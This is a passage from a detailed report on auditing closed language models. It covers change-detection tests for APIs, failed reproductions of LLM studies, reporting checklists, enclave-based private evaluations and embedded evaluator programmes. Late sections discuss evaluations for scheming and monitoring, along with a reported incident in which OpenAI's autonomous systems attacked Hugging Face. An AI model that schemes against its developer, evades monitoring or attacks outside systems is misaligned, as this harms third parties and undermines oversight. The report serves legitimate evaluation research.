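The same group's next method, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), works without token probabilities. It searches for "border inputs", short prompts for which two tokens tie as the most likely output. Low-precision rounding makes these ties fairly common, though without it they should almost never happen. At temperature zero, the model sometimes returns one token and sometimes the other. A tiny change to its weights can break the tie, so that it always returns the same one.

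The monitor sends five such prompts three times each. If both tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model has a 2 × 0.5³ = 0.25 chance of giving the same token all three times on one prompt. The chance that it does so on all five prompts is 0.25⁵, or about one in 1,000.

Over 23 days, this method found lasting changes at eight of 53 endpoints. Together AI's public changelog confirms that one of these changes occurred on 29 January 2026, when the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion parameters. But the method needs a temperature close to zero and a visible first token, and it failed at two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning. Because of these limits, it can't be used on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

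Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, avoid the need for a low temperature with a test like the A-or-B example but with more options. They ask a model to pick an item from a short list of numbers, letters or colours. Each model picks some items more often than others, and those items differ from model to model. The auditor sends five such prompts 50 times each and compares the counts with 1,000 stored answers per prompt from the official service. For four models that Miao and colleagues examined closely, the test gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time. Each audit cost 0.3 to 4.8 cents, and collecting the stored answers cost up to 96 cents per model.

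The 16 models in the study included GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 but not GPT-6 Astra or any Claude Fable model. Miao and colleagues turned reasoning off or as low as each service allowed. A model that reasons at length before picking a colour would cost more to audit. For some models, changing the settings set off the alarm even though the model was the same.

### Provider fingerprints and anchor questions

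A provider can also report its own changes. In 2023, OpenAI added a field called system_fingerprint to its responses and told programmers that outputs could differ when the value changed, because of changes to its systems. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its own cloud, says the field represents the backend configuration the model runs with.

Reading the field costs nothing, but nobody outside the company can measure how sensitive it is. One programmer found that the value changed between identical requests sent in a loop (the forum thread *System Fingerprint is different for the same seed and same model*), perhaps because the requests went to differently configured servers. A new value is therefore weak evidence of a new model, and an unchanged value is only as good as the provider's bookkeeping. OpenAI has since archived the guide that introduced the field. It has also marked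 the accompanying seed setting as deprecated in one of its interfaces and left it out of the newer one, according to a user's post in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*

Anchor questions are a small, fixed set of questions that an evaluator reruns with every evaluation. They work with any model that returns text, including the newest reasoning models. Chauvin and colleagues tested a similar method, using 100 multiple-choice algebra questions, as a baseline for log-probability tracking.

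| Method | What the service must provide | AUC | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Token probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Border inputs | Temperature near zero and a visible first token | 0.90 | $2.20 |
| Algebra questions | Text | 0.88 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | Text | 0.67 | $146 |

*From the two studies by Chauvin and colleagues, at their prices for GPT-4.1. AUC is the chance that a method rates an altered model as more changed than an unaltered one. The border-input figures come from a larger set of altered models, so they aren't strictly comparable with the others.*

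Many of the alterations were tiny, which is why Model Equality Testing does so badly here.

The algebra questions cost about 75 cents per comparison, with ten answers to each question at each date. Reasoning models cost more. If each of those 2,000 answers used 1,000 hidden reasoning tokens, the comparison would cost about $20 at GPT-6 Sol's price of $10 per million output tokens.

Anchor questions detect changes poorly if the evaluator compares only total scores. In the invented example, one run of 500 questions at each date has only about an even chance of revealing a 3-point fall. Comparing the marks question by question works better, and comparing the answers themselves works better still, because a changed model may give a different wrong answer and keep the same score.

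An evaluator should also collect the first set of answers over several days. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, Suzuki (2026) sent 70 prompts five times a day on two consecutive days. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave each prompt the same verdict in all five runs on each day, but one or two verdicts changed overnight. Two full outputs differed 1% to 9% of the time within a day and 18% to 52% of the time between days, under the same model name. An evaluator who had measured normal variation on only one day would probably have concluded that Google had replaced the model, though the cause could have been as minor as different servers.

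For long evaluations, Zhang and colleagues recommend mixing in a few test prompts every day or every few thousand requests, which could catch a change partway through.

### What an outsider can't establish about a closed model

With an open-weight model, an auditor can download the weights, generate as many reference answers as the test needs, and read the model's token probabilities, even if the hosted service hides its own. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses this access to check whether the service's answers are spread evenly through a ranking of the reference model's answers, as they should be if the two models are the same.

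An outsider can compare a closed model's answers only with earlier answers or with answers from another service that offers the same model name. The official service is a good reference for checking a reseller, but outsiders have no similar reference for checking the official service. If the developer had put a different model behind the name before anyone collected the earlier answers, the earlier and later answers would still match. A test can therefore show that a closed service has changed, but not which model it was running at either time.

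An identity test can't show what kind of change took place. Suzuki sent identical requests for the same version of Claude Haiku 4.5 to Anthropic and to Amazon's cloud service. The full output varied between runs on 31 of the 70 prompts at Anthropic and on only 2 at Amazon. A sensitive identity test would probably distinguish the two services, though both presumably use the same weights.

A test that finds no difference only limits how large the change could have been on the prompts used. If the model in the A-or-B example had given 180 As out of 200 at both dates, its true rate could still have risen or fallen by about 6 percentage points. The result would be even weaker evidence about other prompts. Fine-tuning often affects unrelated answers, as Gao and colleagues found, but a new filter on medical questions would not change continuations of Wikipedia articles. The two teams should therefore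 take at least some of their test prompts from the evaluation.

A dishonest provider could defeat almost any of these tests by recognising the prompts and sending them to the genuine model, which Cai and colleagues call benchmark evasion. This risk matters more with resellers than with a developer that has changed its own service for ordinary reasons.

### Proving which model answered

A provider could use cryptography to prove which model it used without revealing the weights. It would first publish a commitment, a short code that ties the provider to one set of weights. It would then attach a zero-knowledge proof to each answer, showing that those weights produced it. Generating these proofs is still very slow. Chauvin and colleagues report that zkLLM, a system from 2024, takes several minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. At five minutes each, proofs for one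 500-question run would take about 42 hours, and the leading closed models are probably much larger.

TOPLOC, from 2025, needs far fewer computing resources because the provider only records a compact summary of the model's intermediate calculations. But the checker has to repeat the calculations with the same weights, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model unless they trust someone who has access to them. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) also depends on a trusted auditor, who uses secret verification material to check the reasoning summaries that ordinary users see.

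Special hardware is the most practical option so far. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that the machine's owner can't secretly alter. The chip calculates a hash of the software and weights loaded into it (a short code that changes if they change) and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. In 2025, Cai and colleagues measured how much this protection slows Llama-3 8B on one NVIDIA H100 GPU. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protected version produced 2.9% fewer tokens per second and took 16% longer to start answering. With a single request, it was about 15% slower overall. They didn't test a model spread over many GPUs, which is how companies run the largest ones.

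Users would have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the model's provider, and someone would have to inspect the serving software to confirm that it used the hashed weights. Cai and colleagues think the main obstacle is getting providers to take part. If a provider agreed, the two teams could compare the signed hashes from March and June. Matching hashes would show that the weights were the same without revealing anything else about them, but the comparison would miss a new system prompt or filter unless the hash covered those too.

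## What happened when published studies were repeated, and what a study should record

Checking whether a model is the same one tested earlier requires answers saved at that time, and many published studies supply neither answers nor code. People who try to repeat these studies often get stuck before they can query the model.

*Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 papers from two software-engineering conferences held in 2024. All 85 reported experiments with language models, and 69 used OpenAI's models. Of those 69, 18 came with code and data that looked complete, but only five of the 18 were complete enough to run.

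The researchers repeated each of the five studies up to 30 times, stopping early if the cost reached about $500. They counted a published figure as reproducible if it fell within the middle 95% of the new results. Two studies passed on most but not all of their figures, and three failed on most or all.

| Task | Published figure | Range in the new runs | Overall verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating programs from Python | 79.9% | 45.6% to 55.3% | Not reproduced |
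| Summarising PHP code | 19.99 | 16.62 to 17.01 | Not reproduced |
| Writing text-search patterns | 11.8 | 7.5 to 9.2 | Not reproduced |
| Finding security flaws (precision) | 75.2% | 53.1% to 81.5% | Partly reproduced |
| Parsing computer logs | 0.953 | 0.952 to 0.953 | Partly reproduced |

*One figure from each study, from Angermeir and colleagues. The scales differ.*

The security study passed partly because its precision varied widely between identical runs. Precision is the share of reported flaws that were real, and any published figure from 54% to 81% would have passed. The original researchers had run their experiments only twice.

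The failure to reproduce the code-summarising study matters more, because it affects the paper's main claim as well as its scores. The paper proposed adding certain information about the code to the prompt. In the new runs, these additions still helped slightly with Java, but they made summaries of Python and PHP worse than those from an ordinary prompt.

These results don't show that OpenAI changed a fixed snapshot. Four of the five studies left the exact snapshot out of the paper or the code, so the researchers repeating them had to choose one. They knowingly used a later version than the original for the text-search study. They also had to rebuild the software that ran the translated programs. Either a different snapshot or different software could have contributed to the fall from 80% to about 52%, and nobody can separate their effects without knowing which snapshot the original team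 used.

### Faults in the code and faults in the model

Angermeir and colleagues list the faults they found in each of the 18 studies. Of the 13 that never ran, ten had faults only in their own materials, such as missing files, coding errors or no record of which versions of other software to install. Two had faults of this kind and also relied on a withdrawn model. Just one failed only because outside services, including its model, had gone. (Two of the five studies that did run had also lost some of their experiments to withdrawn models.)

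Using downloaded open-weight models would therefore probably have prevented at most one of the 13 failures. Most of the failures had ordinary causes that software researchers have complained about for years. The withdrawal of models was the only cause specific to commercial language models.

That balance will probably shift as the studies age, because an author may still be able to find a missing file but can't bring back a retired model. Angermeir and colleagues tried to reproduce the studies about a year after publication and deliberately didn't ask the original authors for help.

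Formal review did not reliably show whether a paper's materials would work. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computer scientists, awards a badge to papers whose code and data reviewers judge to be reusable. A year later, about half of the papers with this badge had materials that were incomplete, broken or badly documented.

### A study that its own author can't rerun

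Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, describes a much newer study that ranked eight open-weight models by how consistently they could list the rules and conditions in a prompt. Sarkar took the measurements between 30 May and 11 June 2026. When Sarkar checked the models again on 17 August, 10 of the 15 named in the study were no longer available, including four of the eight in the ranking.

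Sarkar had reached all of these models through one company's endpoint. An open-weight model protects a study from retirement only if somebody downloads it.

An earlier version of the study reported that models from two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Zhipu, were inaccessible, but Sarkar has withdrawn that finding. The most likely cause was the study's own program, which timed out after 60 seconds and logged any slower answer as a connection failure. Sarkar couldn't confirm this because the models were no longer available.

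Sarkar tested how easily a harness can produce such a failure by sending one prompt to 11 models that were still available, first with a limit of 1,500 output tokens and then with 8,000. Eight of the 11 failed at 1,500 and gave a valid answer at 8,000. The original study had set no limit, so this doesn't explain its failures. But a team that set a limit as low as 1,500 and didn't report it could easily publish a table in which most of the models appeared unable to do the task.

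Sarkar's results also depended on the rule for choosing between batches of runs, because some prompts had gone to the same model in more than one batch. The share of prompt-model pairs that produced identical lists on every run was 28% under one reasonable rule and 20% under another, and the choice changed the figures for four of the eight models. Sarkar had originally applied one of these rules without recording it.

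### Findings that newer models no longer show

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, tested whether old findings hold for new models. They took 50 widely cited findings and ran the same set-up for each on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They then fitted a trend to the results and calculated

$$e = \frac{\text{size of the effect on the trend line in September 2026}}{\text{size of the effect in the original paper}}$$

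An *e* of 1 means that the effect is as strong as it originally was, and 0 means that it has disappeared. Queen and Zou call a finding expired if *e* is 0.2 or less. By this measure, 22 of the findings (44%) had expired, 17 (34%) had weakened, eight had persisted, and three had become stronger.

One of the expired findings comes from a 2023 study in which 55% of the works cited by ChatGPT, then using GPT-3.5, were fake. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invent a citation. If the trend line had fallen to 5%, for example, *e* would be 5/55, or about 0.09.

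The 2023 study could still be correct, and someone who still had the same version of GPT-3.5 might well get 55% again. Angermeir and colleagues tried to reproduce the original result, whereas Queen and Zou tested whether it carries over to other models. A result can pass either test and fail the other. In the invented example, a new model's score of 90% would not show whether the first team's 72% was correct.

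Most of the outdated findings were about errors that newer models no longer make, such as miscounting letters or losing a fact in the middle of a long text. Findings about models' preferences held up better. For instance, models used as judges are now more biased towards their own output than they were in the original study.

The 44% figure may be too high for findings in general. Developers have the most reason to fix well-known failures, and the published prompts could have entered the training data of later models. The trend line also doesn't show differences between models, so a finding can count as expired while the effect is still strong in some models.

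Slow publication makes the problem worse. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) looked at 1,845 publications that compared language models, most of them journal articles. Half appeared more than 474 days after the release of the model they tested. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, gives the example of an April 2026 article claiming that doctoral students outperform generative AI on certain exam questions. The article tested only GPT-4o, which it acknowledges as a limitation.

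Turner advises publishing a preprint before peer review. This would help, but even a preprint goes out of date. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) recommends identifying the tested system and dating the claim. For example, "GPT-4o scored 68% in October 2025" stays true even if later models do better, but "language models score 68%" may be false by the time anyone reads it.

### What to record

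Each of these failures suggests something that the original team could have saved:

| What to record | What went wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The exact model name requested, any version details returned, and the date and time of every run | Angermeir and colleagues had to guess the snapshot |
| Every setting, including defaults, output limits and timeouts | A tight output limit can make a working model appear to fail |
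| Full prompts, the harness, and the versions of all supporting software | Missing files and incompatible software stopped most of the reruns |
| Raw outputs from every run | Nobody can check the marking once the model has gone |
| Refusals, errors and timeouts, kept apart from wrong answers | Sarkar's program probably logged slow answers as failed connections |
| The scoring code and the rule for combining runs | Two reasonable rules gave Sarkar 28% and 20% |
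| Results from a downloaded open-weight model in the same harness | Nobody can tell whether the harness or the service has changed |

The safest way to record the settings is to save each request exactly as the harness sent it, along with the complete reply, because a methods section may list a temperature that the request left out. This takes little storage. If an answer averages 2,000 tokens, or roughly 8 kilobytes, a run of 500 questions takes up about 4 megabytes.

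### Marking saved answers again

Saved answers let other people check the scoring even if the model no longer exists. Suppose the second team's stricter code had rejected ten correct answers because the model had put them in full sentences. With both sets of answers, anyone could mark all 1,000 with the same program. The second team's total would rise from 345 to 355, or 71%, and the gap between the teams would shrink from 3 points to 1.

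Sarkar's audit was possible only because the study had kept 293 raw outputs. The original ranking measured how consistent the models were, and Sarkar used the saved outputs to check whether they were also right, without sending any new requests. On average, the models had found 86% of the items marked in the prompts, but nearly one in five of the items they listed as copied from a prompt didn't match anything marked in it. The check excludes one of the eight ranked models because it was run before Sarkar added the option to save outputs.

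An archive can't show how the model would have answered a different prompt. It also doesn't prove which model wrote the answers, or that the team saved all of its runs rather than only the best ones. Publishing the archive could contaminate the test. A team that wants to keep using its test could publish the score for each question and give the full answers only to people who ask to check them.

### An open-weight model as a control

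Running a downloaded open-weight model through the same harness helps locate the cause of a changed score. Suppose both teams had also put the 500 questions to the same open-weight model, with enough runs to average out most of the chance variation. If its score had also fallen by 3 points, the likely cause would be the second team's prompts, limits or scoring code, since the weights were identical. If only the closed model's score had fallen, the closed service would be the more likely cause.

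For this to work, the second team needs exactly the same file. Michaelov and colleagues recommend that researchers record where and when they downloaded the model and what hardware and software they ran it on, and keep a copy of the file if possible.

About half of the 85 papers that Angermeir and colleagues examined included no comparison with an open model. The researchers didn't test whether such comparisons make a study easier to repeat, so the case for including them is based on reasoning rather than measured results.

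### Reporting rules and whether anyone follows them

Several groups have turned advice of this kind into checklists. Michaelov and colleagues start with a paper's claim and first ask whether any main result depends on how a model behaves in general. If so, researchers have to say whether the system is clearly identified, known to be stable and available to others, and whether they know enough about it to support the claim.

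A team that reports only what a service scored on a particular day can skip the last two questions. For any broader claim, a model behind an API counts as stable only if the provider guarantees that the whole system, including its filters, will stay the same. Without that guarantee, the team needs a strong justification for using the model. Michaelov and colleagues want reviewers to be able to reject papers that don't give this justification.

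*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on what researchers should share. Its eight guidelines cover most of the items in the table above, including model versions, settings, prompts, logs of the model's sessions and an open model as a baseline. They also call for checking the model's output against human judgement. Each guideline separates requirements from recommendations, and the requirements vary with the type of study.

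Baltes and colleagues contrast their approach with less demanding guidelines for research on human–computer interaction, which ask for a prompt only if it is central to the paper's claims, partly to save authors time and space. That may be reasonable for a study of how people use a product. In an evaluation, the prompt can change the score, so leaving it out is much harder to defend.

In psychology, *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility* (McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues, 2026) calls on researchers to prioritise open models and standardise their reporting. Prioritising open models goes further than the open baseline suggested by Baltes and colleagues, which still leaves the closed model at the centre of the study. For standardised reporting, *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (2026) provides a list agreed by a group of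 researchers.

These recommendations are all recent, and there is little evidence so far that researchers follow any of them. Most of the available data describes practice before they appeared. Of the 85 software-engineering papers from 2024, 50 reported their prompts, 29 reported the temperature, and 14 reported other sampling settings such as top-p. Eight didn't name a specific model and referred only to "ChatGPT" or "LLM".

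*Awes, Laws, and Flaws From Today’s LLM Research* reviewed more than 2,000 works from 2020 to 2024 and found that conference checklists reduced some problems but weren't enough on their own. A checklist can prompt researchers to report the temperature, for example, but someone still has to run the code to find out whether a file is missing.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a separate standard for developers' own reports on tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It has 28 criteria, some of which are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to a typical test. They cover the exact model version, the safeguards active during testing, the number of runs, the uncertainty of the score, and one example question and answer. They don't cover the raw outputs, so a report could meet every applicable criterion and outsiders still couldn't check the marking.

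Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard, which McCaslin and Righetti had helped write, to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report fully or partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, but no single test met that many. The best-documented test in the o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly, the best in the Claude report 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini report 5 of 19.

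None of the three reports gave an example question, full details of how the testers prompted the model, or results that would prove the developer's conclusions wrong. All three were published before the standard, so these figures are another baseline. They probably make the industry's reporting look better than it typically was, because Reed and colleagues chose some of the most detailed reports available at the time.

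In one of their examples, OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test about solving problems in virology laboratories. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one right answer from a list. When the test's makers used their recommended version, in which the model has to find every right answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI's report mentioned the format but didn't explain that the easier version might not show a difference between the two models.

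Developers can have good reasons to keep some details of these tests private, since a full account of a weapons test might help someone build a weapon. Reed and colleagues therefore counted a requirement as met if the developer said it had left out a detail for security reasons and an outside party had vouched for it.

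## Testing with inside access while the design stays secret

Reed and colleagues' allowance for withheld details works only if someone outside the company has seen those details. Developers have begun to let selected evaluators see more than customers do, without publishing the design. The kind of access determines what such an evaluator could learn about the fall from 72% to 69% in the hypothetical example.

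### What each kind of access can establish

| Access | What an evaluator can establish with it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary endpoint | What the service scores on a given day, how much the score varies, and whether the answers differ from earlier ones |
| Fixed research snapshot | Whether a gap between two teams comes from the service or from their harnesses |
| Token probabilities | Very small changes in the model, and how likely it finds a given piece of text |
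| Hidden reasoning text | How the model reached a particular answer, including signs that it remembered the solution |
| Configuration and training records | What the service added to the prompt, what changed and when, and which test questions were in the training data |
| Weights | How the model behaves without the rest of the service, and what happens in its internal calculations |

A research snapshot would have to freeze the whole service, which the dated model names that providers sell today don't do. If a provider offered such a snapshot and both teams ran their tests on it many times, any remaining gap between their scores would come from their test harnesses. But customers would move on to newer versions, so scores from the frozen copy would become a less accurate guide to the current product.

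Token probabilities are less useful for reasoning models than for older ones. A model may give the correct answer, "Canberra", a probability of 99% after one chain of reasoning and only 2% after another. The outcome looks almost certain in each request, but because it varies between chains, an evaluator has to sample many of them to find out how often the model answers correctly. The probabilities of the first few tokens would still be enough for a cheap identity test.

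A model's hidden reasoning can reveal things that its final answer doesn't. OpenAI found one sign of contamination in SWE-bench Verified only because it could read GPT-5.2's reasoning. But the reasoning text may leave out whatever produced the answer, so an evaluator can't treat it as a full explanation.

An evaluator with the training records could search them for the 500 questions. Suppose, as before, that 100 of them were in the training data, and that both teams had marked all 100 correct. On the other 400, the first team's score would be 65% and the second team's about 61%. The fall on questions the model hadn't seen would be 3.75 points, so contamination would have hidden part of the fall.

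Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for covert misbehaviour, wants outside parties to examine the later stages of training as a standard part of safety testing. They would look at intermediate versions of the model, its attempts at training tasks, the rewards it received, the fine-tuning datasets, and how the developer responded to warning signs. This is meant to detect scheming (a model secretly pursuing goals its developer didn't intend), but the same records could also show whether a model was trained on something close to a published test.

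The order of the table's rows is not a strict ranking. For example, searching the training data would be more useful for finding contamination than having the weights.

Evaluators also have secrets to protect. Whenever the developer runs the model, evaluators normally have to send the developer their questions, so a secret test may not stay secret. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) uses the term "mutual privacy" for protecting both sides' secrets.

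### The double-blind pilot of August 2026

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test of one of its closed models in which neither side had to hand over its secrets. Previously, according to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), either the evaluator had to share its prompts, which meant the developer might see the questions in advance, or the developer had to share its weights.

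Two organisations tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on Google's cloud through PySyft, a program from the nonprofit OpenMined. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) went first, using unreleased prompts from MLCommons, a benchmarking consortium. Singapore's AI Safety Institute followed with unreleased prompts of its own. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the model's responses.

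The secrecy depends on confidential computing. Servers routinely encrypt data in storage and on the network, but they normally decrypt it in memory to process it, and the machine's operator could read it there. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) explains that confidential computing also protects data while the processor is using it, inside a trusted execution environment. Engineers often call this environment an enclave.

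Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025), in *Mind the Trust Gap*, describe how one user can hold a private conversation with a model in such an enclave:

1. The user's computer and the enclave exchange temporary keys, from which both derive a shared secret.
2. The enclave attests to its hardware, which means proving that it is a genuine NVIDIA H100 chip running in confidential mode.
3. The two sides encrypt and sign every message and add a nonce, a number used only once, so that nobody can record a message and send it again later.
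4. The enclave decrypts the prompt and runs the model inside the sealed environment.

They found the added delay negligible for a model as large as Qwen-32B.

The developer wants to keep the weights secret and the evaluator wants to keep the prompts secret, so each needs to know what program will run before releasing anything. Suppose they approve a program that loads the weights, runs the prompts and returns the answers only to the evaluator, and they record its hash. The developer then encrypts the weights with one key, and the evaluator encrypts the prompts with another. When the enclave starts, each side releases its key only if the hash signed by the chip matches the approved one. If someone at the developer had added a line that copied the prompts to a log, the hash would be different and the evaluator would withhold its key.

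In the pilot, PySyft managed how each side's material was submitted, approved and run. The material included confidential code as well as data, so one side may not have been able to read everything the other side ran. A matching hash can't show that unread code is harmless, so the enclave has to stop that code from sending anything out, and somebody has to check that the enclave does this.

Google also owned both the model and the data centre, so the evaluators were relying on hardware in Google's building to keep their prompts from Google. Confidential computing is designed for this kind of situation. Anthropic lists limits on the operator's access among the guarantees that a provider of confidential inference should give, along with isolated memory and attestation of the running program. Even so, an enclave on machines that neither side owned would have required less trust.

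### What the pilot showed

The main result was that the method works with assets that both sides wanted to protect. An earlier trial had shown less because its model and data were already public. In 2024, OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute used PySyft and an H100 enclave to run GPT-2 on questions from a public biology dataset (OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*). GPT-2, an old open-weight model, stood in for Anthropic's own.

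Neither DeepMind's announcement nor OpenMined's gives a score. Isaac and colleagues refer readers to a technical report for the findings. They describe the model as "frontier class", but Flash-Lite is the lightest version in its family. The model was also more than a year old, since Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) is dated 22 July 2025. A much larger model would run on many chips at once, and they would all have to be inside the protected environment.

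Isaac and colleagues present the pilot as a defence against contamination. The enclave protects the prompts once they enter it, but it can't show whether they had already leaked into the training data, because it would run as designed either way. Evidence about earlier leaks has to come from the test's history or from the training data.

Using the enclave doesn't show that the test is good either. OpenAI's engineers were able to find serious flaws in most of the SWE-bench Verified tasks they reviewed because they had access to the tasks. If a test is secret, only its owner can find the faulty questions. The ICLR blog post *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* examines the risks of leaving evaluation to companies that hold private tests, including financial incentives, conflicts of interest and unintentional bias. MLCommons and a government institute have less obvious reasons to favour one developer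 than a company that sells data to several of them, but outsiders still can't inspect their questions.

Customers would also want to know whether the tested model is the one they use. Google presumably loaded the public version of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but attestation covers only what ran inside the enclave, so the signed hash doesn't show that the public endpoint serves the same model. The evaluators could check this by sending a few hundred non-secret prompts to both and running an identity test on the responses. Stronger evidence would require the public service to attest to the same hash, which would mean using confidential computing for ordinary customers too.

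Sealed evaluations could still make closed models much easier to retest. If the developer kept the encrypted weights and the approved program after retiring a model, a second evaluator could load the same files years later and confirm from the hashes that nothing had changed. The second evaluator could then add a control the first hadn't thought of. This would give closed models one of the main advantages of open weights, for as long as the developer agreed to release its key.

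The name "double-blind" is misleading. In a double-blind drug trial, neither the patients nor the researchers treating them know who is getting the drug, so their expectations can't affect the result. In the pilot, both sides knew which model they were testing, and no treatment was compared with a placebo. The only thing hidden from each side was the other's property. Bucknall and colleagues' term, "mutual privacy", is more accurate.

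### The September 2026 commitments

An enclave lets an evaluator test a finished model but not see how the developer trained it. In September 2026, several companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company as its employees do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the commitment in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised "employee-like access" on 12 September. The heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and Elon Musk, also called for AI companies to embed outside organisations. In a separate agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

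Altman made his promise after details were disclosed of how OpenAI's own autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). The incident arose well before evaluators usually see a model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught it. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, and many depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model.

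More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations responded with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for evaluators who are independent of the company, several evaluating organisations with different expertise, openness about methods and findings, protection from retaliation, and the same access as the company's own highly privileged staff. They also wanted evaluators to be able to publish their evidence, with only temporary redactions for a few stated purposes.

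Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) proposes building evaluations around four claims that a developer must be able to defend: training did not reward the model for subverting its developer, strong tests found no tendency to do so, the model never attempted it during internal use, and monitoring would detect any reasoning that led to it. The evaluator then looks for evidence against each claim.

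This is a better plan than giving people inside access and asking for their impressions, because it specifies in advance what would count against the company. But the four claims are not equally easy to check. A sample of records can refute the claim that something never happens, but can't establish it. Suppose an evaluator reads 3,000 randomly chosen records of internal use and finds no attempt at subversion. By the same rule that applies to repeated failures, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1%, which would mean 10,000 attempts in ten million records.

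Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states the underlying objection in its title. An evaluator who has read everything but can publish only a general verdict gives readers little they can use. OpenAI accepts part of this point in its guidance on third-party evaluations, which calls for reports to specify what claim the test was set up to examine.

### What has happened since

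Anthropic was the first to act, announcing a partnership with the consultancy Accenture on 18 September. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators will be able to watch models develop during training, follow the decisions behind them and speak directly to employees. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist for what the evaluators should see or how they should report it.

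The signatories of the open letter wanted evaluators to have no other significant business with the company they evaluate. Accenture helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it would need to show that its other work doesn't depend on Anthropic's goodwill. METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of frontier models, is an easier case. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR had a team with employee-like access at the company by 15 October and will publish the results of its risk assessments.

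On 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research has a team of six working there for four months on its four claims. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures the company's own monitoring missed. Goodfire will study models' internal calculations, mainly to benefit OpenAI's researchers. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review the company's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.

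The terms at OpenAI meet some of the letter's conditions but fall well short of others:

| What the open letter asks for | Terms at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees | Transluce can use a handful of models and selected evaluations, and has to request anything further |
| Direct conversations with relevant staff | Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list |
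| Narrow, time-limited redactions | OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove any non-public information |
| Public release of findings | Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Unfiltered contact with the board | Transluce's unredacted findings go to the board's safety committee |
| No payment that depends on the findings | Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI |

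*From the AI Evaluator Forum, Transluce and NPR.*

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that this access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's September promise. He thinks it may well satisfy the weaker White House Accord.

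The most useful term may be the right to describe the restrictions, because it lets readers know where the evaluation has gaps. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo negotiated a similar right, which *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls "meta-transparency". If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can't publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. But if OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined.

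As of early December 2026, these programmes have produced more agreements than findings. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI begin this month, so its report will not appear before 2027. The companies brought the evaluators in to study safety, and none of the announced assessments is meant to explain why a capability score changed between two dates. Someone with full employee access could probably do that in an afternoon by looking up which versions of the model, hidden prompt and filters were running on each date.

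### What the law requires

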